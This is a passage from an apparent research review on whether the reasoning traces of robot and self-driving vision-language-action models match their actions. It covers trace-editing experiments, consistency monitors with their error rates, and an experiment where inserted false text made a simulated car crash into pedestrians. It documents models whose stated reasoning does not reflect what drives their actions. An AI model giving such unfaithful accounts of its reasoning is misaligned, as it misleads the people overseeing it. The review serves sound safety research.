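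The text seems to have affected the driving through statements about braking. On the hard drives, the number of statements such as "slow down" or "yield" rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after them grew from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. TRUST changes only the text, so this is good evidence that the car responds to it. In one example, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, and its trace said to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers substituted a trace about the yellow arrow, the car slowed down.

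More cautious text could have reduced collisions even if it was no more accurate. A useful control would insert the same number of braking statements at random moments. If that prevented as many collisions, the benefit would come from slower driving rather than from a better description of the road.

### Correcting traces during manipulation

TRUST corrected DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text but did not improve the robot's performance. The tests used LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changed textures, changed lighting and distracting objects. The first table shows how often each type of claim was correct.

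| Type of claim | Before | With TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot holds the object | 69.3% | 90.2% |
| What to do next | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| Spatial claims | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Which object is which | 94.4% | 93.1% |

Over 1,509 episodes, the success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. From these counts, the 95% interval for the change is about −2.2 to +1.0 points, so correcting about a fifth of the claims about grasping raised the success rate by one point at most. The result is weak evidence about spatial claims, because TRUST barely changed how often they were right.

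Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movement matched the trace. About 81% of traces included an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten steps, the fingers moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they did not move that far either way. TRUST raised the share that moved in the stated direction to 14.0% and lowered the share that moved in the opposite direction to 10.4%.

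Some of the cases where the gripper didn't move are probably not failures to follow the stated intention. A gripper that is still travelling towards a cup shouldn't close yet, and one that already holds the cup can't close much further. The researchers identified intentions by keyword search, which could also pick up sentences about a later step. The results for intentions to release are harder to explain in these ways, because the gripper opened after 8.7% of them and closed after 23.7%.

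These figures measure reasoning-action consistency. To test dependence, the researchers replaced the traces in 100 episodes and ran each episode again.

| Trace given to the model | Success | Gripper commands that differ from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | none |
| True statements | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp claims inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identities changed | 87% | 25.8% |
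| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Next action inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No trace | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. The robot did no worse with a gibberish trace than with a true one, and no worse when the trace called for a release instead of a grasp. The distance the gripper moved toward its target also barely changed, differing by at most 1.3 mm on average in any condition.

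Karnik and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the actions depend on the trace, though not in the direction the text implies. Even that is uncertain, because once an edit has changed one action, the robot reaches later steps at a slightly different time or place, and a gripper that closes a moment earlier counts as a disagreement. Re-inserting the original trace would show how much disagreement arises without an edit, but they report no such run.

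### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies changed the object names in DeepThinkVLA's traces. Trinh and colleagues found that performance fell by about 20 points, while Karnik and colleagues found no drop. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. In their earlier runs, Trinh and colleagues measured the effect of swapped names separately for each LIBERO suite.

| Suite | What the robot needs language for | Cost of swapped names in the trace | Cost of swapped names in the instruction |
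|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | To choose among ten goals in one scene | 19.3 points | 85.2 points |
| Spatial | To choose between two identical bowls | 6.2 points | 36.0 points |
| Long | Very little, since most scenes have only one task | 4.7 points | 32.5 points |
| Object | To choose the item that goes in the basket | 3.2 points | 22.3 points |

A false trace lowers performance most in the suites where a false instruction also lowers it most. In every suite, the drop from a false trace is between a seventh and a quarter of the drop from a false instruction. We would expect this if the model treats the trace as a second copy of the instruction and uses both only to the extent that the image doesn't determine the goal.

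Karnik and colleagues drew their 1,509 episodes about equally from the same four suites, but they do not say which suites the 100 episodes with replaced traces came from. If the mix was similar, the expected drop, based on the figures above, is about 8 points. If all 100 came from the Goal suite, the expected drop is about 20 points, which would have been easy to detect.

Sample size accounts for part of the remaining difference. For changed object identities, the 95% interval of Karnik and colleagues runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. In the other study, the average loss over all four suites was 8.3 points, with an interval from 4.8 to 12.2. The intervals overlap only between losses of 4.8 and 5 points, so the results are barely compatible.

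The edits may also have differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced every name throughout the trace, including the object to pick up and the place to put it. Karnik and colleagues inverted one category of claim at a time and give few details about the names they used. If the correct name remained elsewhere in a trace, the model could still have used it.

The method of insertion is a less likely explanation for the 19-point loss. Trinh and colleagues checked it at a single state, where re-inserting the model's own trace changed the numbers in the action by at most 0.024, compared with 0.126 for swapped names. They didn't re-insert original traces over whole episodes. But they used the same procedure to insert traces with reversed spatial words, which caused almost no loss, so insertion alone can't have caused the 19-point loss.

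In the other study, all seven replacement traces scored above the original's 86%. Insertion might have helped slightly, but one unlucky set of original runs would produce the same pattern, since all seven comparisons use that 86%.

The larger TRUST experiment is compatible with the name-swapping study by Trinh and colleagues, which found that only claims about object identity mattered. TRUST mostly corrected claims about grasping and the next action. Object identities were right 94.4% of the time before correction, so there was little to gain from correcting them.

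Reversing the spatial claims had no detectable effect in either study, though in the smaller one the interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8. Therefore, even if a checker found that every "left" in DeepThinkVLA's traces was wrong, this might help very little in predicting whether the robot will succeed.

### Traces that help during training

DeepThinkVLA did as well without a trace as with one, which leaves open why robots trained on traces often perform better. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three possible reasons. Learning to write traces might improve how the model represents the scene, traces might make the actions easier to learn, or the extra tokens might give the model more computation.

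To separate these, they trained versions of the same model in different ways. One version learned to write traces first and to act afterwards. Another learned both at once, with some traces left out (reasoning dropout) so that it could later act with or without a trace. A third received traces during training but didn't have to learn to write them, and a fourth received meaningless filler tokens in place of reasoning.

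On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, the model that wrote a full trace before each action succeeded 90.8% of the time. The version trained with some traces missing reached 89.4% without writing any. Compared with a model that never had traces, success was 5.4 points higher for a model that first learned to write them and 2.9 points higher for one that received them without learning to write them. Filler tokens lowered success by 3.8 points on average, so extra computation doesn't explain the benefit.

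Most of the gain on these tasks came from what the model learned in training, and the model kept that gain when it stopped writing traces. Higher success after training on traces is therefore no evidence that the robot uses its traces when it acts.

Writing the trace did help on a real robot with a wider range of tasks. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks are so alike that the model can memorise the reasoning for each. This explanation could also apply to the DeepThinkVLA results, since both studies of that model used LIBERO tasks.

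Removing a trace also tests something different from falsifying it, because a robot that can do a task without a trace may still follow a false one. In LIBERO-Goal, DeepThinkVLA could in principle get the goal from its instruction alone, yet false names in the trace lowered its success.

### A correction that changed the outcome

Zawalski and colleagues provide the clearest case of a manipulation robot responding to its trace. They had ChatGPT revise the robot's traces to reflect a person's remarks, some of which were spatial, such as "the screwdriver is in the back right corner". Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%, though the robot kept each revised trace for only five steps.

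The researchers also added corrections to the instructions given to OpenVLA and RT-2-X, two models that write no traces. Neither improved as much. This suggests that corrections worked better in the trace than in the instruction, at least for a model that had learned to act on traces.

The experiment doesn't fully test dependence. ChatGPT could change many claims at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The person also supplied information that the model lacked and chose when to interrupt. A control that interrupted at the same moments but put the original trace back for five steps would show how much of the gain came from the content of the correction. The result does show that text can steer a manipulation robot in a useful direction, so what the two studies found in DeepThinkVLA may not hold for other models.

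### Moving a box or a path

Editing a word in a trace only loosely predicts how the action should change, because "left" doesn't specify how far. Editing a box or a path gives a much more precise prediction. GraspVLA and MolmoAct generate coordinates, so they could support this test, but DeepThinkVLA can't, because its traces locate objects with phrases such as "center-left".

Suppose a tester moves the cup's box by Δ*b* and the point where the gripper closes moves by Δ*g*, both measured in centimetres on the table. The share of the shift that the robot follows is

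$$s = \frac{\Delta g \cdot \Delta b}{\lVert \Delta b \rVert^2}.$$

A robot that relies entirely on the box has *s* = 1, and one that ignores it has *s* = 0. If 4 pixels correspond to 1 cm, moving the box 24 pixels to the right shifts it by 6 cm. If the gripper then closes 4.5 cm further to the right, *s* is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

Shifting the cup's box by several distances is more informative than shifting it by one. A robot might follow the box when it shifts by 1 cm and still covers most of the cup, but go to the cup itself when the box is 9 cm away over bare table. Such a robot uses the box as a hint and the image for the details. Moving the plate's box by the same distances is a control, because it shouldn't change how the robot approaches the cup.

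If a tester moves the bounding box in GraspVLA's trace but keeps the grasp pose that follows it, the robot may still go to the old location. This test measures only the box's direct effect on the action. Letting the model generate a new pose also measures the box's effect through the pose.

To test a stated path, the tester can keep its first point on the gripper, where the robot really is, and route the rest around the other side of a kettle. The tester then checks which side of the kettle the gripper passes, because both routes end at the cup and the success rate may not change.

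## What checks on driving models have found

Much of the evidence on whether written reasoning matches movement comes from driving, because driving datasets already contain most of what a checker needs. They record the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians and the path a human driver took. Some driving models also generate a reason before a path, and outside researchers can download and run them.

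NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the most studied. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training traces that each cover one explicit driving decision and include only its causes. An invented example is "Nudge left because a van blocks the right side of the lane", where a nudge is a small sideways shift without changing lanes. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, writes its reasoning sentence and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Most of the checks below compare the sentence with this planned path, so they don't require the car to move.

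### What a fidelity of 42.5% measures

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips, with different random seeds. They searched the 300 traces for keywords and compared the results with automatic 3D labels of road users and with the planned paths. They report an overall reasoning fidelity of 42.5%.

This figure is the average of two scores, computed on the 282 runs with labelled obstacles. Action fidelity, 49.6%, is the share of stated actions that fit the path. Entity fidelity, 35.3%, compares the objects in the trace with those in the scene:

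$$F_{\text{entity}} = \frac{\text{objects both mentioned and present}}{\text{objects mentioned, relevant, or both}}.$$

The formula penalises omissions as well as errors. For example, the trace "Keep distance to the car ahead" is correct but scores 1/3 if the labels also list a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement. A pedestrian counts as relevant anywhere within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. Alpamayo's training traces leave out whatever didn't motivate the decision, so some of the low score comes from the trace format. Claims about a vehicle ahead matched the labels 98.1% of the time, and claims about crossing traffic matched 75.4% of the time.

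Mayumu and colleagues also report missed pedestrians in 94 of the 282 runs, which they call a critical blind spot. Each clip ran three times, so the misses could come from as few as 32 clips. Missing a pedestrian who is stepping into the road would be serious, but the count doesn't separate such cases from people walking along the pavement.

In a separate measurement, mean reasoning-action consistency was 48.3%. The rates for individual manoeuvres were all higher: 100% for nudging and keeping the lane, 69.0% for slowing down and 62.1% for stopping. There were 78 mismatches, which would be only 26% of the 300 runs if each occurred in a different run. The paper doesn't explain why the mean is lower than these figures suggest, though traces with no recognisable action may have pulled it down.

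Some of the stopping failures could also come from the rule, which requires a final speed below 0.5 metres per second. A car that starts at 15 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 2.2 metres per second after 6.4 seconds, so its path would fail even though the car is stopping. The paper gives formulas for stopping, slowing and turning but none for nudging or keeping a lane, which makes the two perfect scores hard to judge.

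Finally, the researchers blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. The path changed in 97.7% of 265 runs. In 38 runs (14.3%), it changed while the text stayed the same, which they call a silent failure. However, "keep lane" can describe two slightly different paths equally well. The model's text also varied between seeds in 88 of the 100 clips with the same image, so the test needs a control for random variation.

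### Matching a sentence to a lane

A planned path is a list of positions, while a phrase such as "nudge left" describes movement relative to the lane, so checking the phrase means measuring the path against the lane. In one example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 generates a reasoning trace about nudging left around a rubbish bin. Its planned path does move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The path still ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, because the road bends right.

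Their monitor makes this comparison automatically:

1. It takes a detailed road map and lists the routes that the car could follow from its current position.
2. For each route, it measures the sideways offset $e_k$ of every path point from the lane's centre, and it keeps the route with the smallest $\sum_k e_k^2$.
3. It gives a language model the trace, the raw path and the offsets from that route.
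4. The language model scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

To test the monitor, Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of traces and paths from simulated scenes and labelled them by hand. They first set aside 50 traces as unreliable, 43 of them because they contained a claim that the images didn't support. Of the 75 traces that involved keeping a lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 that involved changing lanes. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

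Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 didn't match the path. The table shows how well several checkers found them.

| Checker | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matches wrongly flagged (of 74) | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases and thresholds | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, raw path | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with lane offsets | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| Opus 5.5, raw path | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Opus 5.5, with lane offsets | 21 | 4 | 25 |
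| Jev 1.14, with lane offsets | 23 | 22 | 45 |

Lane offsets helped mainly by preventing false alarms on bends. The small Qwen model with lane offsets did better overall than Opus 5.5 without them. The best checker caught 81% of mismatched traces and wrongly flagged 5% of matching ones, so 84% of its alarms were correct. That share would fall to about 44% if 5% of traces were mismatched instead of 26%.

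Speed is a problem for a monitor in a moving car. Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, while Qwen typically took 30.5 seconds to check one using the lane offsets. Jev, which picks a score without generating text, took about 0.1 seconds but raised many false alarms. Yu and colleagues couldn't time Opus because they ran it in batches. The monitor may not need to check every plan, since consecutive plans overlap.

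Mismatches were more common among unsafe paths. Seven of the nine paths that the researchers labelled unsafe didn't match their traces. The best checker flagged all seven, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths. The other two matched their traces, so no consistency check could have found them. The monitor doesn't check for false claims about the scene, because people had already removed traces that contained them. One person labelled most of the pairs, and a second person relabelled only ten.

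### When agreement and influence come apart

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and influence in the same models. It ran Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION in the CARLA driving simulator. ORION answers three questions in text before it plans a path.

Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down with the speed that the path called for. ORION scored far better than Alpamayo 1.5, with its text and path agreeing 92% of the time at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane, compared with 13%. The researchers say the Alpamayo models brake early and are already crawling well before they reach the obstacle, so the path holds the low speed while the text still calls for slowing down.

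The researchers then replaced only the text. As a control, they re-inserted each model's own text, which had essentially no effect. The table shows how much the replacement text changed the distance the car planned to travel on an empty city street, over three seconds for ORION and two for Alpamayo 1.5.

| Text inserted | ORION | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | +0.19 m | −0.35 m |
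| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.17 m | +0.08 m |
| A text that ORION had generated before braking | −0.43 m | not tested |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m | not tested |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | not tested |

ORION's path depends on its text, but not on what the text means. A warning about a pedestrian made it plan to go further, and a repeated word slowed it more than any sensible sentence. The text ORION generated before braking recommended keeping the same speed. Its text and path probably agree so often because both respond to the image. ORION illustrates why *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

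Alpamayo 1.5 responded in the direction that each inserted text implied, which a general disturbance wouldn't explain. When the researchers inserted "stop for the stationary car" throughout a drive on an empty road, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds. They also inserted a false instruction to accelerate because the road was clear in scenes with a real obstacle, where the model always stopped without the false text. The car then crashed in all four trials with a pedestrian near the kerb and in three of four with a pedestrian in the middle of the lane. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane.

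These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, which differ from CARLA's images, and a model that interprets images less accurately may rely more on the text. ORION's result doesn't have this weakness because ORION was trained on CARLA.

### Changing the text and the image separately

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events in the format the models were built for. They also tested ORION and another model, AutoVLA. For each edit to the text, they measured the average distance between the new path and the original, then subtracted the distance caused by a harmless paraphrase. The last row of the table shows the change when they blanked the cameras instead.

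| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 m | 0.18 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Text replaced with filler | 0.44 m | 0.19 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.02 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 m | −0.02 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Decision negated | 0.04 m | 0.11 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 m | 2.41 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

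ORION was tested on a different set of 799 scenes, so results are easier to compare within a column than across columns. The paths of AutoVLA and ORION change most when the text is removed or made meaningless. Alpamayo 1.5's path hardly changes when its text is removed, but it does change when the meaning of the text is altered.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, because even the largest of these effects in Alpamayo 1.5 is only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The comparison is harsh, because even a model that follows an edit completely may move its path much less than blanking the cameras does. For example, if an edit changes a nudge of 0.75 metres to the left into an equal nudge to the right, the path moves by at most 1.5 metres, less than half the effect of blanking the cameras. Like the score in *Fast ECoT*, the distance does not account for direction.

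AutoVLA's text also usually agreed with its path but had little influence on it. On the 799 scenes, the path went to the side stated in the text in 187 of 202 cases, but negating the decision moved the path only 0.02 metres more than paraphrasing it did.

The second experiment changed the image and let the model generate a new reasoning trace. The researchers used an image editor to remove an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera frames. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new traces they inspected still treated the removed object as present. This is good evidence that the models mention these objects because they are visible.

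The new path didn't always fit the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from a nudge right around a truck to a nudge left away from another vehicle, but its path stayed nearly the same. The paper's main text gives no rate for such failures.

### Whether the text or the path is at fault

When a trace and a path disagree, either could be the better response. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests this with KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of a thousand unusual scenes such as accidents, road closures and construction sites. It compares ten models, some built for driving and others general-purpose.

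A small language model classified four steering and acceleration actions in each trace, and software derived the corresponding actions from the path. All four matched in 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the driving model. Requiring all four to match is a strict standard. For Alpamayo 1.5, 61% of individual actions matched, but all four matched in 15.9% of scenes. This is close to the rate of about 14% (0.61⁴) expected if matches were independent.

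Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of how a car moves to convert each driving model's stated actions into a path. They scored this path and the driving model's own path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. The path built from the stated actions had the higher average score for eight of the ten models. For AutoVLA, it scored higher in 86% of the cases where the two scores differed. The researchers conclude that these models reason well enough but fail to turn the reasoning into a path.

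For the weakest models, the conversion itself could explain part of the gain. Molmo2-ER, a general model for robots, improved the most, from 2.15 to 3.49. Some of the smaller models copied the car's past path as its future one, and almost any physically sensible path would be better than that. A useful control would send a fixed instruction, such as "keep going straight at this speed", through the same conversion.

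The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners, whose own paths scored higher than their stated actions. The conversion puts the stated actions at a disadvantage in this comparison, because a few coarse actions can't capture a whole path. Even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 after conversion. Alpamayo 2's own paths averaged 5.06, so its stated actions had little room to score higher.

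The study also includes OneVL, whose text can't influence its path because the model plans from internal vectors and a separate component writes the explanation. All four actions still matched in 39% of scenes, the highest rate of the four driving models.

### Do Alpamayo models follow their reasoning?

The published answers range from "strongly causal" to weakly coupled, and the consistency rates vary just as widely.

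| Study | Version | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayumu and colleagues | R1 | Mean consistency, by keywords | 48% |
| Mayumu and colleagues | R1 | Nudges that fit the path | 100% |
| Manalu and colleagues | R1 | Path ends on the stated side | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Manalu and colleagues | 1.5 | Path ends on the stated side | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5 | Reliable traces that fit the path, by human labels | 74 of 100 |
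| Wagner and colleagues | 1.5 | All four actions match | 16% |
| Wagner and colleagues | 2 | All four actions match | 14% |

Model version doesn't explain these rates. In each study that compares two versions, both versions score almost the same, but the two results for sideways movement in Alpamayo-R1 are 100% and 49%.

The model version seems to affect how strongly the text influences the path. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path six times as far as Alpamayo-R1's. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, inserted braking texts had five to eight times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1, based on the published averages. Like Manalu and colleagues, they point to reinforcement learning in the newer model as the likely cause, but they note that it also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. The sources disagree about how the older model was trained.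 Manalu and colleagues say it had only supervised training, while Yu and colleagues mention reinforcement learning to make its text and actions agree. The public version may differ from the one in NVIDIA's paper.

The choice of metric explains much more of the disagreement. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the checkers flagged between 22 and 50 of the same 100 traces, in which people had found 26 mismatches. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found a similar problem in text-only agents. When a program searched one model's free text for its decision, 26.4% of the model's actions seemed to contradict the text. When the model had to mark its decision with a tag, only 0.7% did.

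The type of manoeuvre matters because each metric fails on different ones. Stopping and slowing depend on the time window, as the braking example shows. For sideways movement, the reference frame is critical. Manalu and colleagues judged left and right by where the path ended, apparently without correcting for the road. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car at 15 metres per second covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds and ends up

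$$\frac{96^2}{2 \times 1000} \approx 4.6 \text{ metres}$$

to one side, about three times the nudge around the rubbish bin. AutoVLA's paths for "left" and "right" typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns, and turns are large enough to show up anyway.

Bends in the road may not fully explain these scores. On straight roads, correct nudges should still end on the stated side, so a model that always followed its text should score clearly above 50%. The 95% intervals for the two Alpamayo models extend only to 54% and 58%. Either nearly all the roads bent, or the cars had returned to the middle of the lane by the end, or some of the paths contradicted the text. Rescoring the same paths with lane offsets would help determine which explanation is right.

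The remaining disagreement is about how much the reasoning text influences the planned path. When Wagner and colleagues hid the text from the part of the Alpamayo models that plans the path, the paths became very slightly better. Replacing the text with nonsense had only a moderate effect, and they concluded that the actions depend weakly on the reasoning. This is compatible with the strong effects that Nguyen and colleagues found. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path by 0.01 metres more than a paraphrase did, while negating the decision moved it by 0.60 metres. The model can plan without its text, but a clear false statement still changes the plan. The TRUST experiments on the same model are consistent with this, since the car slowed down more when its text contained more statements about braking.

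### What carries over to robot arms

The methods carry over from driving models to robots better than the numbers do. For example, paraphrases would be a useful extra control when a tester edits a robot's trace. Lane offsets also have a counterpart in manipulation. If a robot places a cup on a moving tray, "left of the plate" should be measured from the tray, because the tray's movement could otherwise hide the robot's movement.

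These driving studies provide little evidence about claims of contact, such as "The robot has grasped the carrot." A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, whereas for a car, touching another object is nearly always a failure, and the checks only need object positions.

A gripper also often hides the object as it closes, which is when the claim matters most, whereas a car's cameras usually have a clear view of the vehicle ahead while the car brakes for it. This makes the reference used to check the claim less certain. It also complicates the object-removal test, because an image editor would have to erase a cup, for example, from between the gripper's fingers without altering them.

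Driving checks can tolerate position errors about a hundred times larger than checks on tabletop robots can. Mayumu and colleagues count a sideways movement as a turn once it exceeds one metre, so an error of 10 centimetres in the recorded positions would rarely change the result. On a table, the same error is wider than a cup. A robot study that copied these methods would need much better calibration and would have to leave more claims unscored.

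## What a passed check shows about faithfulness, and how text-only reasoning compares

A robot's trace describes a table that anyone can measure, while a language model's written reasoning often seems to have nothing outside it to compare with. This suggests an argument for trusting robot traces more:

1. The physical scene makes a spatial claim true or false, whatever the model writes.
2. If a trace gets the scene wrong, it doesn't reflect what produced the action.
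3. Text-only reasoning has no independent reference of this kind.
4. Embodied traces therefore allow a check on faithfulness that text-only reasoning lacks.

Spatial claims in a robot's reasoning trace can be checked against the true state of the scene, at least when a simulator or sensor can provide that state. But a trace that gets the scene wrong can still be faithful, and much text-only reasoning can also be checked against an independent reference.

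### Four combinations of accuracy and use

Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose a cup stands on the left of the table, but the model misreads the image and puts the cup's box on the right. The arm follows the box and misses the cup. The trace is wrong about where the cup is, but it is faithful because it shows why the arm went to the wrong place. A trace with a correct box can still be unfaithful if the box had no effect on the movement.

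| Claim about the cup | Does the action depend on it? | Accuracy check | Does the claim reflect what produced the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| True | No | Pass | No |
| False | Yes | Fail | Yes |
| False | No | Fail | No |

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, and its actions depend on 60% of all the claims. If the actions are equally likely to depend on true and false claims, they depend on 540 of the true claims and 60 of the 100 false ones. Knowing whether a claim passed the check then doesn't help predict whether the actions depend on it.

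There is reason to expect the claims a robot uses to be more accurate than those it doesn't. Errors in used claims can spoil the task, so training for success should correct them, while errors in unused claims don't affect the task and can persist. Suppose the robot uses 600 of 1,000 claims, and that 95% of the used claims and 80% of the unused ones are accurate. It would then use 64% of the claims that pass (570 of 890) and 27% of those that fail (30 of 110). A failure would be evidence that the robot didn't use the claim, but a pass would be only weak evidence that it did, raising the probability from 60% to 64%.

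### Why false claims are more informative

If the bounding box is right and the arm goes to the cup, the robot may have used the box or ignored it. A wrong box distinguishes the two cases, because a robot that relies on the box goes to the wrong place, while one that works from the image should still go to the cup.

This fails when the same perceptual error affects both the box and the movement, for example when a model mistakes a bowl for the cup. The table gives invented probabilities for each case.

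| What happens | Claim used | Claim unused, separate errors | Claim unused, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, arm goes to the stated place | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False claim, arm goes to the stated place | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| False claim, arm goes elsewhere | 10% | 95% | 30% |

When the arm follows a false claim, the odds of use rise by a factor of 18 if errors are separate (90/5), but by only 1.3 if they are shared (90/70). When the arm departs from a false claim, the odds of use fall by a factor of 9.5 or 3, respectively. Departing from a false claim is therefore good evidence against dependence, but the arm may follow one only because the model misread the image.

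Editing the claim while keeping the image fixed rules out a perceptual error that affects both the claim and the action. If a model chooses its words partly at random, a tester can do the same without an edit by running the model many times on one image. Suppose the arm goes left after traces that put the cup on the left and right after traces that put it on the right. A perceptual error can't explain the difference, because the image is identical each time. This works only if the random choices behind the action are separate from those behind the text. Traces also tend to differ in several claims at once, so the result applies to the trace as a whole.

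### What the proof of necessity assumes

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* argues that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient. It treats a driving model's reasoning as a chain. The image *o* leads to a description *z*₁, then a justification *z*₂, a manoeuvre *z*₃ and an action *a*, and each depends only on the one before:

$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3).$$

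In such a model, changing one step can affect the action only through the steps that follow. The paper calls this mechanistic faithfulness. It then defines the consistency of a trace as

$$F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u, v),$$

where the product covers the five pairs that Pinocchio scores, and *R* is 1 if the two parts of a pair fit together and 0 if they don't. The proposition is that if a model is mechanistically faithful and the judge that supplies *R* is always right, *F* equals 1 for every trace. The converse fails because a model can write consistent traces and still compute its actions by another route.

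The chain is a demanding assumption, because each step has to carry everything from the image that the later steps need. "Move left" doesn't give the distance to the cup, so a robot with only those words couldn't grasp it. VLA models usually still have the image as an input when they generate the action, and the paper's general formula for a reasoning model includes it too. A robot that used the text to choose a cup and the image to find the cup's exact position would fail this definition, though most people would call its trace faithful about the choice.

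Judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, a perfectly consistent model passes all five checks only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

The proof sketch also assumes that a step generated from the previous one fits it, which is true only if the model makes no mistakes. The misplaced cup shows how this can fail. Suppose a robot misreads the image, describes the cup as being on the right, gives that as its reason to move right, and moves right. Each step depends only on the one before, so the robot satisfies the chain exactly and is mechanistically faithful. But the description doesn't fit the image, so *R* is 0 for that pair and *F* is 0 for the trace.

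The proposition could still hold if a description counted as consistent whenever its content came from the image, even through an error. But the judge that labelled Pinocchio's training data had to decide whether the description fitted the image, and a description that puts a cup in the wrong place doesn't fit. For the pair closest to a spatial accuracy check, a trace can therefore fail and still be faithful.

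The later links have the same weakness in principle, because a model can depend on a word and still respond to it wrongly. The driving model ORION comes close to this. When researchers replaced its text, its path changed, but not in the way the new text implied.

### Text-only reasoning can be checked too

Many statements in text-only reasoning have a reference as independent as a simulator's, and sometimes a more exact one.

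| Claim | Reference | Main source of error in the check |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is to the left of the gripper | Simulator or sensors | Reference frame, calibration, hidden objects |
| 17 × 6 = 102 | Calculator | Almost none |
| This function sorts the list | Running the function | Tests cover only some inputs |
| Alex is a father, so Alex is a parent | Logic solver | Translation into formal logic |
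| The Ajay River is in India | Atlas | Ambiguous names |
| The cup is on the left, so I moved left | None | No check is possible |

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each reasoning step with a logic solver. The model writes each step as premises, any background knowledge, and a conclusion. A language model translates these into formal logic, and the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, meaning that it can't be false if they are true.

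Without this checking during generation, GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, but 24.6% of its steps did not pass the solver's checks. Gemini 2.5 answered 79.3% of questions correctly on FOLIO, another logic test, and 75.6% of its steps were unverified. An unverified step can still be correct, since the translation may have failed or the solver may have reached no decision.

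Visual checks also have limited coverage. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports that an average of 14.2% of steps were unverifiable. Abstract claims accounted for 42% of these and hidden objects for 31%. The 14.2% figure can't be compared directly with the solver's figures, because the visual study counts failed steps and unverifiable steps separately.

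Mathematical reasoning can be checked in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. *Safe* (2025) translates each step into Lean and lets the translating model mark steps that Lean can't handle. According to *FaithformBench* (2026), Lean reliably checks a formal statement, but that statement may not mean the same as the original sentence. A robot checker has a similar problem when it turns "left of the gripper" into a formula, though it can avoid this for boxes and points, which are already numbers.

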